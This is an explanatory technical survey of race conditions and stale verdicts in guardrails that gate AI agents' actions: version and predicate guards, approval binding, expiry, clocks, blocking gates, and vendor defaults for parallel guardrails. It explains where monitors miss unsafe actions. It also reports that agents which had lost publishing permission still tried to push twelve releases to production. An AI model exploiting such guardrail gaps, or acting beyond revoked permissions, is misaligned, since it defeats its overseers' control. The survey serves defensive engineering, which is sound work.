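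The state can change between the version comparison and the write unless the two happen as one atomic step. Suppose the payment tool confirms version 17, the employee's refund raises it to 18 a millisecond later, and the tool then writes. The shop pays twice even though the comparison was correct. When Zheng and colleagues forced changes into this gap, a check separate from the write prevented no unsafe writes. The same check allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts when changes arrived at random times, so an ordinary load test could make it look almost as safe as an atomic check.

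### ShiftGuard: harmful and harmless changes

Zheng and colleagues built ShiftGuard, a benchmark that measures how well different guards tell harmful changes from harmless ones. It contains sixteen operations on computing infrastructure, including restarting a failed job, promoting a data snapshot, deleting an unused file and granting a role. Each operation has a written list of conditions that make it safe. The researchers inserted a change between the agent's read and its write, either one that broke a condition or a matching one that left them all true.

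Three small open models made 3,456 proposals in a simulator. The researchers replayed the same proposals under every guard, so the models' varying answers could not explain differences between guards. They also implemented the operations in a PostgreSQL database and used a separately written program to check the stored results.

They compared three guards:

- The global-epoch guard keeps one counter for the whole system and blocks the write if the counter has moved.
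- The version guard blocks the write if the record that the agent read has a new version number.
- The predicate guard ignores version numbers and tests the safety conditions on the live record, in the same statement that writes to it.

In the earlier example of the snapshot at version 17, the guards respond as follows:

| Change before the write | Global epoch | Version | Predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
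| Validation fails, version becomes 18 | Block | Block | Block |
| An audit counter rises, version becomes 18 | Block | Block | Allow |
| A program writes a monitoring note elsewhere, version stays 17 | Block | Allow | Allow |

The PostgreSQL test ran 3,520 scripted decisions under each guard, of which 1,600 involved a harmless change:

| Guard | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes blocked | Tasks completed safely |
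|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Global epoch | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version, held by the runtime | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Predicate | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The last column also counts tasks that the competing change had already completed, which is why the predicate guard scores higher than no guard. All three guards had median times under 0.2 milliseconds, so speed is no reason to choose the cruder ones.

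The researchers chose the mix of changes, so the 80% is not an estimate for real systems. In a separate test, sixteen programs changed records at random times. The version guard needlessly blocked 4.8% of attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were. With 70% harmless changes, the predicate guard completed 77.8% of attempts safely, compared with 33.5% for the version guard and 3.5% for the global-epoch guard.

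The information an agent receives about a blocked action affects whether it tries that action again. The researchers told agents about 1,839 blocked actions that had become unsafe. When the message said only that the version had changed and gave a reading from a replica, the agents retried the same action 48.2% of the time. This rate fell to 26.6% when the current state was attached, to 5.2% when the message said that a safety condition had failed, and to 1.6% when it named the condition.

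### Model-supplied versions and missing conditions

The version guard worked perfectly only when the runtime, the software between the model and the database, supplied the version number. When the model supplied it, 4.9% of the replayed decisions led to unsafe writes. For example, suppose the model saw version 17 but writes 18. Validation then fails, and that failure raises the record to version 18. The numbers now match, so the guard lets the agent promote the bad snapshot.

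Nearly all of these unsafe writes came from Phi-4-mini, which had a rate of 14.7%, compared with at most 1.1% for the other two models. Using a better model reduces the problem, but having the runtime attach the number removes it and adds almost no overhead.

The predicate guard depends on its list of conditions instead. These are the five hazards that it missed because the list left them out:

| Operation | Change that the conditions did not cover | Version guard |
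|---|---|---|
| Grant a role | The approval expires | Blocks |
| Promote a snapshot | Someone promotes a newer snapshot | Blocks |
| Replace a leaked credential | Another replacement is already under way | Blocks |
| Delete an unused file | A job starts to refer to the file | Allows |
| Give a job more workers | The shared quota runs out | Allows |

The version guard stopped three of these because the change happened to touch the record it tracked. It can catch dangers that nobody wrote down, which is a reason to keep it despite its needless blocks. The other two changes were in separate tables, and even the global-epoch guard missed them because its counter did not include writes to those tables.

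### Rechecking only what a change affects

One compromise is to use a version change as a reason to look again rather than a reason to stop. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, describe a prototype called ATR that records each condition behind a pending action and the data on which it depends. When something changes, ATR looks up the affected conditions and tests only those. Their example is a refund of 80 pounds that awaits approval under a limit of 100:

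| Change during the wait | Response |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Update the name and keep the refund |
| The limit falls to 90 | Keep the refund |
| The product turns out not to be defective | Plan again |
| The limit falls to 50 | Block |
| Another worker pays the refund | Block |

ATR gave the intended response to all fifteen scripted changes in three workflows. A simpler guard that replanned at every new version also prevented all the invalid actions, but it discarded every action that was still valid.

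ATR tested an average of 0.6 conditions per change, compared with 6.0 for a program that retested everything. With 4,093 recorded reads, ATR took 9.3 microseconds and the full recheck took about 2.6 milliseconds. Both times are short compared with a model call that lasts seconds, so ATR is more useful for the replanning it avoids.

Wang (2026), in *Matoi*, examines which parts of an earlier check a system may safely reuse. Let D be the data on which an analysis of an action's consequences depends, and let X|D be the values of those data in state X. The system may reuse the analysis if

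X(now)|D = X(checked)|D

Suppose a workflow refunds $73 and notifies the helpdesk. The analysis stays valid if the dashboard gets a new colour theme, but it must be redone if the notification goes to a new destination. If the refund ceiling falls from $80 to $40, the analysis is still accurate, but the refund is no longer allowed. Matoi therefore always checks current permissions, remaining budgets and earlier executions of the same action, even when it reuses an analysis. If a value changes and then changes back, the analysis can become valid again, but this does not restore a spent budget.

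With identical inputs, reuse reduced the total work by only 3.49% in the JavaScript version and 1.79% in the Python version. In five of the twelve groups of workloads, the margin of error included zero savings. The live checks still have to run, and confirming that an old analysis still applies also takes work. Selective revalidation should save more when the original check takes a lot of computation, as with a guardrail that runs a large language model, but neither study tested that.

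Both methods need a complete record of dependencies. When Lyu and colleagues deleted the one critical link in 1%, 5% and 10% of unsafe cases, ATR wrongly allowed 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of all unsafe cases, respectively, so nearly every missing link let an invalid action through.

### Binding an approval to content, state and one use

A check before a write may also miss some of the write's effects. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The agent's command makes this change, but it also sets off a trigger, which is code that the database runs automatically after certain writes. The trigger adds a notification that nobody approved, and the database reports success.

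Their system, EffectMatch, binds the approval in three ways:

- Content: the application lists the permitted changes in advance, including how many times each may occur.
- State: the approval applies only to the current state of the task and the current revision of the plan. If the company blocks the vendor in the meantime, the approval no longer counts.
- One use: EffectMatch marks the approval as spent before the first step that could have an effect. It stays spent after a crash, so a retry cannot use it to pay again.

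EffectMatch then runs the command in a database transaction that it keeps open, and records every write, including those that triggers make. Let A be the approved changes and E the actual ones. In the example,

E = A + {new notification}

so E and A differ, and EffectMatch undoes both writes. If they are equal, it commits that same open transaction. This is the freezing strategy applied to the result of an action, since the copy that passed the comparison is the one that takes effect. If EffectMatch cannot establish that it saw every change, it fails closed.

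The researchers removed these protections one at a time:

| Protection removed | Failures that EffectMatch otherwise stopped |
|---|---|
| Comparison of A with E | 144 of 144 wrong results committed |
| Link to one execution and its starting state | 45 of 45 approvals accepted for the wrong execution |
| Single use | 20 of 20 replays repeated the effect |
| Link to the checked copy | 20 of 20 substituted copies committed |

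In the last test, the checked copy marked the invoice "paid" and the substitute marked it "cancelled". The researchers constructed all these failures, so the counts show that each protection has a separate function, but not how often anyone would need it.

On 206 simulated business tasks, run three times each, EffectMatch saved all 618 correct results. It also rejected every wrong result that the researchers produced by omitting or repeating a write. A simpler program, which undid the work whenever a tool reported an error, lost 21 correct results and saved 276 wrong ones. EffectMatch added about one millisecond to a typical task.

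Writing A is the harder part. For the 206 tasks, the researchers took A from saved correct runs, which a company would not have for a new request. For only fifteen tasks, they worked A out independently from the request, the starting data and the business rules.

### Dependencies that no token covers

A version comparison protects only the data whose version tokens it compares. The deployment whose approval the owner had revoked still passed such a comparison and went ahead, because the software had not changed. Lyu and colleagues reproduced the problem with refunds. They validated a refund, changed the refund policy and then attempted the write. All 100 writes succeeded when the database compared only the order's version, but it rejected all 100 when it also compared the policy's version in the same atomic step.

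This solution requires the database to have access to the policy's current version at the moment of the write. It may not have that access if another service manages permissions. In one ShiftGuard test, the program checked a separate authorization table for permission and then wrote to the record. Revocations that arrived between these two steps led to unsafe writes in 9.1% of decisions.

Collecting more tokens can also mislead a system if it checks each one separately. Santos-Grueiro gives this example:

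1. A manager gives approval 3 for a support ticket at version 7.
2. The ticket moves to version 8, and the manager gives approval 4 for that version.
3. The manager revokes approval 4 but leaves approval 3 in force.

A program might check separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval names the current version. Approval 3 passes the first test and approval 4 passes the second, so the program allows a change that no valid approval covers. The program should check that the same approval meets every requirement.

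Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, enforces the stricter rule. If different services manage approvals and tickets, the approval service issues a reservation for one exact action, and the ticket service uses it up in the same atomic step as the write. In one experiment, agents fixed software bugs, lost permission to publish to the production system, and then tried to publish their fixes there anyway. A service that checked only the software accepted all twelve unauthorized releases from three leading models, but accepted none when it ran the full check.

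### Write skew

Two transactions can each be valid and still break a rule together, even though they write to different records. Database researchers call this write skew. Suppose the shop requires at least one human reviewer on duty while its assistant pays refunds. Ana and Ben are both on duty, and two scheduling agents handle their requests to leave:

1. Ana's agent reads both records, sees two reviewers on duty and decides that Ana can go.
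2. Ben's agent reads both records, also sees two and decides that Ben can go.
3. Ana's agent changes Ana's record and Ben's agent changes Ben's.

Nobody is left to review refunds, even though each agent can check that the version of the record it writes is unchanged. Consistent snapshots don't prevent this either. Under snapshot isolation, a common database setting, each transaction reads from a snapshot taken at its start, and the database rejects a commit only if another transaction has written to the same record since then.

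Let R₁ and W₁ be the records that the first transaction reads and writes, and R₂ and W₂ those of the second. Write skew can occur when

W₁ ∩ W₂ = ∅, but W₁ ∩ R₂ ≠ ∅ and W₂ ∩ R₁ ≠ ∅

so neither overwrites the other's work, but each changes something that the other relied on. To prevent it, the database has to compare the versions of everything a transaction read, in one atomic step with its write. Whichever agent commits second then finds that the other reviewer's record has changed. MasuGate avoids the problem by locking the shared data instead.

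Many databases offer a serializable setting that detects these conflicts. In the ShiftGuard tests, PostgreSQL's version allowed no unsafe writes under the declared conditions. Its median time was 0.68 milliseconds, compared with 0.19 for the predicate guard, and it had to retry whenever a competing change altered the row. For an agent, a retry may mean another model call, so the extra tokens matter more than the milliseconds. Khan found that checking everything the agents had read added about 8% to token use in one workload and made no clear difference in the others.

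The file deletion that escaped ShiftGuard's guards follows the same pattern. One transaction deletes a file because no job refers to it, while another adds a job that refers to the file. Zheng and colleagues tried two repairs, with 100 trials of each in each situation:

| Deletion method | Unsafe deletions, reference saved earlier | Unsafe deletions, reference added at the same time |
|---|---|---|
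| Original conditions | 100% | 100% |
| Also search for references | 0% | 100% |
| Lock the file's record, then search | 0% | 0% |

The search alone failed in the overlapping case because the database had taken its snapshot before the other transaction committed. The lock worked because both transactions had to obtain it before checking anything. It raised the median time for a deletion from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. The repair works only if every program that adds references uses the same lock.

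### Services without conditional writes

Versioned state is hardest to use with outside services, because the service that makes the change also has to make the comparison. Under the HTTP standard, a server "MUST" evaluate an If-Match condition. Thomson (2025), answering a question on the HTTP working group's mailing list, explained that this applies only to servers that choose to support the header, and that most resources don't support it. A server may therefore ignore the condition and accept an outdated update. Before relying on the header, the shop's engineers could send a harmless test update with an old ETag and see whether the server refuses it.

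If the service offers no conditional write, the shop can compare versions itself. *Authority at Commit Time* uses an outbox, a table of unsent commands. In one atomic step, the system compares the versions, records its verdict and adds the command to the outbox. A separate program then sends the command with a unique identifier, so a payment provider that recognizes repeated identifiers pays only once.

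This shortens the check-use window from the model's working time to the delay in sending, but does not close it. An employee's telephone refund would also have its own identifier, so this one would not stop it unless that refund went through the same system. In a local test, 18 approved commands produced exactly 18 effects. Eight other actions bypassed the outbox using direct credentials, and all eight took effect. The system found them afterwards by comparing its records with the outside service's log.

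Zhang and colleagues found the same limit when they applied EffectMatch's comparison to GitHub issues. Their program read each issue back after updating it and detected all 40 cases in which someone had changed the title. It could stop the steps that depended on the update, but the changed titles remained. Lyu and colleagues recommend that a system refuse an irreversible action if the target cannot check the evidence for that action at commit.

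## Timestamps and expiry: how long a verdict stays good

If a payment provider offers no conditional write, it cannot compare versions for the shop, but the shop can always record when it last read the state. The payment tool can then reject a verdict based on a read that is too old. The timestamp shows how old the read is, but not whether the state has changed since. A week-old approval may still be valid, while the guardrail's pass on order 1182 went out of date three seconds after the guardrail read the record.

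A verdict's age has to be counted from when the guardrail read the record. Suppose the guardrail reads the record at 10:00:02, takes four seconds to reach a verdict and stamps its pass 10:00:06. At 10:00:09 the pass looks three seconds old, but the data it is based on was read seven seconds ago. A payment tool with a five-second limit that counts from the stamp would wrongly accept the pass.

Network engineers call a closely related quantity the age of information. At time t it is

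A(t) = t − u(t)

where u(t) is the time at which the sender generated the newest update that has arrived. If a parcel company sends a location every 60 seconds and each message takes 5 seconds to arrive, the age climbs to 65 seconds, drops to 5 and starts climbing again. A guardrail that reads the shop's copy therefore begins with information that is 35 seconds old on average, before it has done any work of its own.

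### Acting safely on old permissions

Krishnan, Niu and colleagues (2008), in *Stale-Safe Security Properties for Group-Based Secure Information Sharing*, asked what a system may still allow when its information could be out of date. In their example, group members share encrypted documents and can read them offline. A central server keeps the membership list, and each member's computer refreshes its copy from time to time. If the administrator removes someone just after a refresh, that person can keep reading until the next one.

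How much this matters depends on when the document joined the collection. The removed member was entitled to read anything already there at the last refresh, and could have done so then, but she may never have been entitled to read a document added later. The computer should therefore refuse any document added since its last refresh, for much the same reason that Zanzibar refuses to check new content against an older access list.

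Let r be the time of the latest refresh that confirmed the permission, q the time of the request and p the time of the action. Krishnan and colleagues define two main properties:

- Weak stale safety requires r < p. The refresh may come before or after the request, but any refresh since the request must also have confirmed the permission.
- Strong stale safety requires q < r < p, so the computer has to refresh after the request and before the action.

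Each has a "timely" version that also limits the age of the confirmation, p − r, and the age of the request, p − q. Without these limits, weak stale safety would allow an action based on a month-old refresh.

The weak property lets people read offline, which is often worth the risk. Changes are riskier, because a removed member could insert harmful code that others run before the server can undo it. A refund is also a change, so the shop should confirm the customer's permissions after the request arrives. Even then, someone could revoke a permission between that check and the payment, though the timely version limits how long that gap can be.

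Expiry can depend on use instead of time. Krishnan and colleagues also describe a usage count, which lets a computer open a fixed number of documents before it must refresh. They chose it because the user of an offline computer may be able to alter its clock. The count works like the limit on an agent's calls per permission.

### How quickly approvals expire

The right time limit depends on how fast the relevant state changes. Shraga and colleagues measured this in five simulated systems: the sensor network that should lose no more than 10% of its packets, a program that tunes a cloud-computing simulator, an online marketplace that repairs its own faults, a vision service that switches between object-detection models, and a dispatcher that assigns jobs to workers.

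The method was to replay recorded runs:

1. Record the state of the system and the proposed action at every step.
2. Have a fixed rule-checker judge the action on the state at the time of the proposal.
3. Keep the action the same, substitute the state from K steps later, and have the same checker judge it again.

K ranged from 1 to 10. To apply such results to a real system, engineers have to convert the delay between observation and action into steps:

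K = ⌈delay / time per step⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A two-second delay in a system that acts every quarter of a second gives K = 8.

After eight steps, the verdict had changed for 5.3% of proposals in the job dispatcher and 48.4% in the sensor network. In the marketplace, the rate rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight, so a faster guardrail would have helped. In the sensor network and the simulator tuner, the rate was already near 48% after one step and barely changed afterwards, so cutting the delay from eight steps to one would have achieved little. The rate would be 50% if passes and blocks were equally common and the later verdict were independent of the earlier one.

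These rates include blocks that became passes, which are missed opportunities rather than dangers. Shraga and colleagues report two other measures, and the three answer different questions:

| Measure | Cases in the denominator | Result after eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict change | All proposals, with changes in either direction | 5.3% to 48.4% across the five systems |
| Approval expiry | Proposals that went ahead and were acceptable when checked | 3.4% to 24.7% across the five systems |
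| Invalidity at use | Proposals that a language model approved, rightly or wrongly | 11.5% to 36.8% across four models in the sensor network |

### Estimating a validity horizon

Shraga and colleagues then built a filter, the Freshness-Bounded Shield, that gives each approval its own expiry time. It follows one number, such as the packet loss, and divides its distance from the limit by its recent speed of change:

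horizon = min(maximum horizon, margin / volatility)

The margin is the distance to the limit on the safe side. If the number has reached or crossed the limit, the filter rejects the action outright. The volatility is a running average of recent changes, in which the newest change counts for a tenth:

new volatility = 0.1 × |latest change| + 0.9 × old volatility

A small minimum value keeps the volatility above zero, so a briefly motionless system does not get an unlimited horizon.

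Suppose the packet loss is 6% and the limit is 10%, so the margin is 4 percentage points. The old volatility was 0.4 points per step, and the loss has just changed by 1.4 points. The new volatility is 0.14 + 0.36 = 0.5 points per step, and the horizon is 4 / 0.5 = 8 steps, so the system may use an eight-step-old approval. If the loss were 8% with the same volatility, the horizon would be only four steps, and the filter would reject that approval.

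If the loss could never move by more than b per step, an approval would be safe for K steps as long as Kb did not exceed the margin. The filter uses an average instead of that maximum, so it offers no guarantee. In the example, a 5-point jump in a single step would take the loss to 11%, although the horizon was eight steps.

The researchers compared the full filter with versions that used only the margin or only the volatility. These are the approval-expiry rates after eight steps:

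| System | No filter | Margin only | Volatility only | Full filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor network | 24.0% | 0% | 23.9% | 0% |
| Simulator tuner | 24.7% | 0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| Marketplace | 13.8% | 0% | 8.9% | 1.8% |
| Vision service | 6.8% | 0% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Job dispatcher | 3.4% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The full filter reduced the range from 3.4–24.7% to 0–1.8%. The margin alone reduced it further, but these rates count only the actions that each version let through, so a filter can achieve a low rate by rejecting too many. The researchers checked for this in the sensor network by comparing average rewards, where closer to zero is better. The full filter removed the expired approvals there without lowering the average reward, which was −960 with or without it. The average was −965 with volatility alone and −1,050 with the margin alone.

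A fixed deadline scored −1,200, the worst result. Every approval in that test was eight steps old, so a fixed deadline could only accept all of them or reject all of them. Given the low score, it probably rejected them all. If so, the score shows the effect of never using an approval. The test provides little evidence of how a well-chosen deadline would perform in a system with varying delays.

The results have other limits. The researchers tested the filter only on the rule-checker's approvals, never on a language model's. Replay does not capture how the system would have developed if it had delayed or rejected an action. Steps represent different lengths of time across the five systems, and the reward comparison covers only one system at one delay.

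The formula also needs a quantity whose distance from a limit can be measured. A customer's remaining refund allowance qualifies, but order 1182 is either refunded or not, and the filter could not have predicted from the record that an employee was about to pick up the phone.

### Clocks that disagree

Every expiry rule assumes that the system can measure age correctly. When one machine stamps the reading and another checks it,

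measured age = true age + error of the second clock − error of the first

If the payment tool's clock runs three seconds behind the guardrail's, a seven-second-old record looks four seconds old and passes a five-second limit.

When servers' clocks disagree, timestamps can also put events in the wrong order. Google Cloud's documentation for *Spanner*, its distributed database, gives the example of a customer who has $50 in each of two accounts, deposits $200 and then withdraws $150. If the server handling the withdrawal has a slow clock, the withdrawal can get the earlier timestamp. A program that reads the balances as of a time between the two timestamps would then find a total of minus $50, and the bank might charge a penalty for a debt the customer never had.

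Even one machine's clock can jump when an administrator or a time-synchronization program corrects it. Operating systems therefore offer a monotonic clock, which never runs backwards, for measuring elapsed time. But it usually counts from an arbitrary point, so readings from different machines aren't comparable.

### Leases, pauses and fencing tokens

Even perfect clocks would not be enough, because a program can pause between checking the clock and acting. Kleppmann (2016) illustrates this with leases, which are locks that expire after a set time so that a crashed program cannot hold them forever. A program may confirm that its lease is valid, pause without detecting it, and then write to a file after the lease has expired and another program has taken over.

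Such pauses can come from a slow disk, an overloaded processor or a garbage collector, which frees unused memory and has sometimes stopped programs for several minutes. HBase, a widely used database, once had this bug. Checking the lease again just before the write does not help, because the pause can come after that check. The network can also delay a request after the program has sent it. In one incident at GitHub, the network held up packets for about 90 seconds.

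The solution is a fencing token, a number that increases each time the lock service grants the lease:

1. Program A gets the lease with token 33 and then pauses.
2. The lease expires. Program B gets it with token 34 and writes to the file.
3. Program A resumes and sends its write with token 33.
4. The storage server has already processed token 34, so it rejects the write.

The decision no longer depends on anybody's clock. Kleppmann wants every access to carry the token, including reads. Suppose only writes carry tokens, and program B has read the file but not yet written to it when program A's late write arrives. The server has not received B's token, 34, so it accepts A's write with token 33, and B continues working from contents that are now out of date.

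Google had used the same idea in its lock service for some years. Burrows (2006), in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, calls the token a sequencer. It records the lock's name, whether the holder has exclusive use, and a generation number. For servers that cannot check sequencers, Chubby offers a lock-delay, which keeps a lock unavailable for up to a minute after its holder fails. Burrows calls this imperfect, and a packet delayed for 90 seconds would arrive after the lock-delay had ended.

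Kleppmann was criticizing Redlock, a lock for the data store Redis. Its designer, antirez (2016), replied that people need locks most when the resource offers no other control, for example when it is a physical object or another company's service, and that storage hardly needs a strong lock if it can reject late writes. The first point is right, and version comparisons have the same limit, since a payment provider that ignores tokens will accept the late write with token 33. But this doesn't make an expired lease safe. antirez added that Redlock reads the time again after acquiring the lock, which catches delays up to that point, and conceded that a later pause is a problem for every lock that expires.

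A fencing token shows only which program held the lease last, so Program B may hold the newest token and still act on a verdict that went stale an hour ago.

### Clocks that count events

Fencing tokens work because they number events instead of timing them. Leslie Lamport generalized this in *Time, clocks, and the ordering of events in a distributed system* (1978). In Lamport's sense, one event happened before another if the first could have affected the second, either because the same program did both in that order or because a chain of messages leads from the first to the second. If neither could have affected the other, they have no order.

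A Lamport clock is a counter in each program. The program adds one at every event and attaches the count to its messages. On receiving a message, it moves its own counter to one more than the larger of the two counts. If event a could have affected event b, then

L(a) < L(b)

The reverse does not hold, since an event with a lower count may be unrelated. The counts also don't measure age because, as Lamport told the magazine Plus, "they're just counters".

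A vector clock removes the ambiguity by keeping a separate count for every program. Event a could have affected a different event b exactly when no count in a's vector is higher than the corresponding count in b's. Suppose the vector on the guardrail's pass includes seven events from the telephone desk, and the employee's refund is the desk's eighth. A payment tool that has been notified of the refund can detect that the guardrail's check did not account for it.

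*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) uses vector clocks to control when agents may act. In the main example, one agent tests a software patch, a second looks for security flaws, and a third, the committer, decides whether to merge it. The agents' messages carry vector clocks and the latest known results. The committer may merge only if both reviewers' latest known results are for this version of the patch, the tests have passed with no known failure since, and the security scan has cleared it with no known critical problem since.

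Comparing arrival times would be less reliable because messages can arrive out of order. With vector clocks, a delayed "passed" cannot replace a newer "failed" that the committer has already received. Bollig proved that each agent's monitor evaluates such conditions correctly, and had a computer check the proof. For this example, the monitor took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. The overhead grows with the number of agents. In another test, going from 2 to 32 agents raised the added data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes.

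The committer can use only information that has reached it. In one of Bollig's scenarios, a later test has failed, but the message reporting the failure has not yet arrived. The condition therefore holds, and the committer mistakenly merges the patch even though the monitor has worked correctly.

### Waiting out the uncertainty

Logical clocks also miss influences outside the system, such as Alice's telephone call to Charlie. Spanner, the database Zanzibar runs on, handles such cases by using physical clocks with known error bounds.

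Google's clock service, TrueTime, returns an interval, [earliest, latest], that is guaranteed to contain the true time (Corbett, 2013). The uncertainty, ε, is half the interval's width. Machines synchronized with GPS receivers and atomic clocks every 30 seconds. Google assumed that a machine's clock could drift by up to 200 microseconds a second between synchronizations, or 6 milliseconds in total. Communication added about 1 millisecond more, so ε varied between roughly 1 and 7 milliseconds.

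Spanner gives each transaction a timestamp s no earlier than "latest". It then keeps the result hidden until "earliest" has passed s, a delay known as commit wait. If transaction 2 starts after transaction 1 has committed, then

s₁ < commit of 1 < start of 2 ≤ arrival of 2's commit request ≤ s₂

The first inequality comes from the wait and the last from the choice of timestamp. The timestamps therefore follow the real order, even if the only link between the two transactions was a telephone call. The expected wait is at least 2ε, or about 8 milliseconds when the uncertainty ε is at its typical value of 4 milliseconds. Much of this wait usually overlaps with the time Spanner needs to copy the data.

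The guarantee depends on the error bound, so Google removes machines whose clocks drift too fast. Spanner Omni, a version that customers run on their own machines, runs without the special hardware. According to Google Cloud's *TrueTime and external consistency*, its clock uncertainty depends partly on the network delay to a central time server. With some exceptions, Spanner Omni also does not support moving a running virtual machine to another computer.

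Commit wait lets the payment tool rely on Spanner timestamps as version numbers and check whether the order has changed since the guardrail read it. It doesn't keep the guardrail's verdict valid for longer, because the employee can still refund the order at the next timestamp.

| Method | What it orders | Does it limit age? |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp with expiry | Nothing reliably, if the clocks may disagree | Yes, apart from clock errors and pauses |
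| Lease | Nothing by itself | Limits how long the holder may act, with the same exceptions |
| Fencing token | Successive holders of one lock | No |
| Lamport clock | Causes before their effects, but unrelated events also get an order | No |
| Vector clock | Causes before their effects, and it identifies unrelated events | No |
| Spanner's commit wait | Transactions in real time | Not by itself, but the timestamps show age to within a known error |

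### Fixed or adaptive expiry

A fixed limit is easy to explain and audit. The shop can derive one from the earlier exposure formula. With two invalidating changes an hour and a tolerated risk of 1%, a verdict should expire after about 18 seconds. But changes often cluster, so the same limit may be too long in a busy hour and needlessly short for the rest of the day.

An adaptive time limit can shorten as activity rises, but only if the activity affects the measured number that sets the limit. It reacts late to sudden changes, and an attacker could keep that number steady until the approval arrives. A sensible compromise is to let the limit vary below a fixed maximum, as the formula of Shraga and colleagues does. For yes-or-no facts, such as whether a permission has been revoked, a short fixed limit is safer than one based on a number that can't predict the change.

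### What happens after expiry

Once a verdict has expired, the system still has to choose what to do. If the payment tool holds back a refund, the customer waits, which is usually harmless. But if the sensor network keeps its old radio settings while interference is growing, it may lose more packets than it would have with the rejected adjustment. Shraga and colleagues warn that neither inaction nor holding the previous action is safe in itself. They propose recording with every approval what was checked, when the system observed it, when the approval expires and what the system will do then.

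Chubby has a cautious fallback of this kind. Each client estimates when its session with the server will expire, erring early to allow for network delay and differences in clock speed. At that point the client can't tell whether the server has ended the session, so it empties its cache, holds back the application's requests and tries to restore contact for up to 45 seconds by default. Work resumes if it succeeds; otherwise the requests return an error.

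The fallback may also run far more often than its designers expect. If verdicts stay good for four steps and the guardrail needs eight to produce one, every approval expires before it arrives. Asking again doesn't help, because the next approval will be just as late. The system then normally runs on the fallback, so engineers should test it as thoroughly as the actions it replaces.

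## Blocking until verification completes

When a guardrail is slow, a program may act before the verdict arrives. In one version of the refund story, the payment tool paid at 10:00:04 while the guardrail was still checking. The simplest protection is a blocking rule, under which no decision takes effect until its verdict has arrived.

### What waiting guarantees

Blocking makes the action wait until the check finishes, but the record can still change after the check reads it. In the original refund example, the payment tool waited for the guardrail's pass and still paid a second time, because an employee had refunded the order in the meantime. To prevent this, the system must keep the record unchanged until it pays or check the record again when it pays.

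Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, works out when blocking really does prevent unsafe effects. Let u be the list of effects that have already happened, x the effect that is waiting, and L the set of acceptable histories, including the empty one. The gate should release x only if

ux ∈ L

where ux is the history with x added at the end. Every completed history then stays inside L if four conditions hold:

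1. Every effect passes through the gate.
2. Checks and effects happen one at a time, so the gate judges x against the real history u.
3. The gate rejects every x that would take the history outside L.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the gate itself, stops the effect.

In the proof, the empty history is acceptable, a blocked effect leaves the history unchanged, and a released effect leads to another acceptable history. In the refund example, the employee's payment joined the history after the guardrail had read it, so the guardrail judged the tool's payment against an old u. Ferrando notes that when operations overlap, the check and the release must be atomic, or the designer must argue separately that the overlap is harmless. A conditional write provides this atomicity in a single database, and MasuGate provides it with a lock.

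Ferrando built such a gate and tested it on an agent that responds to computer incidents. One monitor allowed a repair only if someone had approved it within the last six steps and the agent had saved a checkpoint within the last three. The other inspected the destination and text of outgoing reports. Of 34 scripted tool calls, six were unsafe. All six ran without monitors, two ran with either monitor alone, and none ran with both. The gate blocked none of the 28 safe calls.

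The gate also depends on what its monitors receive. In a second test, the agent had approval to report on one incident and tried to report on another. The gate blocked the report, but when Ferrando removed the incident's identifier from the monitor's input, the report went out. The monitor also counts only the events that reach it toward the six-step limit, so if an engineer filters out routine diagnostic events to save time, an old approval appears more recent than it is.

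The gate itself added little delay. A guarded tool call took 0.30 milliseconds with no monitors and 1.17 milliseconds with eight monitors that returned results immediately. Longer delays come from the checks, and a guardrail that runs a language model can take seconds.

### Guardrails that run alongside the agent

To avoid that delay, some products start the agent and its guardrail together. As of March 2026, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, the Agents SDK, still did this by default for input guardrails, which screen the user's request. According to *Guardrails*, OpenAI's guide to the JavaScript version, the model may already have run tools by the time a guardrail triggers.

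Suppose a guardrail needs two seconds to recognize a fraudulent refund request, and the shop's agent needs one second to call the payment tool. The guardrail correctly flags the request and the SDK stops the agent with an error, but the payment has already gone out and the customer keeps the money. The agent paid before the guardrail had reached any verdict, so the failure did not come from a passing verdict that had gone out of date.

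If developers set the `runInParallel` option to false, the guardrail finishes before the model starts. *Guardrails and human review*, a newer OpenAI guide, recommends this when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and its sample code sets the option to false. If a developer leaves the option out, the guardrail runs in parallel with the model.

Even in blocking mode, an input guardrail runs only for the first agent in a chain. If that agent hands the customer to a refund agent, the refund agent's input guardrail doesn't run. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put a check next to the tool that causes the effect. The SDK's tool guardrails run before every call to a custom tool and can reject it, but they don't cover the built-in tools for running shell commands, operating a computer or applying patches. Those tools need another gate to meet Ferrando's first condition.

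Running several guardrails at the same time can create a smaller version of the same problem. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* warns of race conditions when a parallel check rewrites the input. If one guardrail passes a customer's message while another replaces part of it, the model receives text that the first guardrail never checked. The shop can avoid this by first running the guardrails that rewrite text, then running the rest in parallel on the result.

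### Showing text before or after the check

Chat products usually display an answer as the model generates it, so their developers have to choose whether to show each piece before or after it is checked. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for AI models, offers both options. Its synchronous mode holds text back until the filter has examined it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains that in asynchronous mode, the user receives each piece immediately while the filter works in the background. Once the filter finds something inappropriate, it blocks the pieces that follow.

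Asynchronous mode cannot mask sensitive information, presumably because a filter can't hide a card number that the customer has already read. Microsoft's similar option also removes the buffering delay, but when Microsoft announced it, only customers approved to modify their content filters could use it.

Suppliers have chosen different defaults:

| Product | Default | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
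| OpenAI's Agents SDK, input guardrails | Agent and guardrail start together | Guardrail finishes first |
| OpenAI's separate Guardrails library, output | All checks finish before the user sees anything | Text appears while checks run |
| NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, streamed output | User receives each piece, then the check runs | Each piece appears only after it passes |

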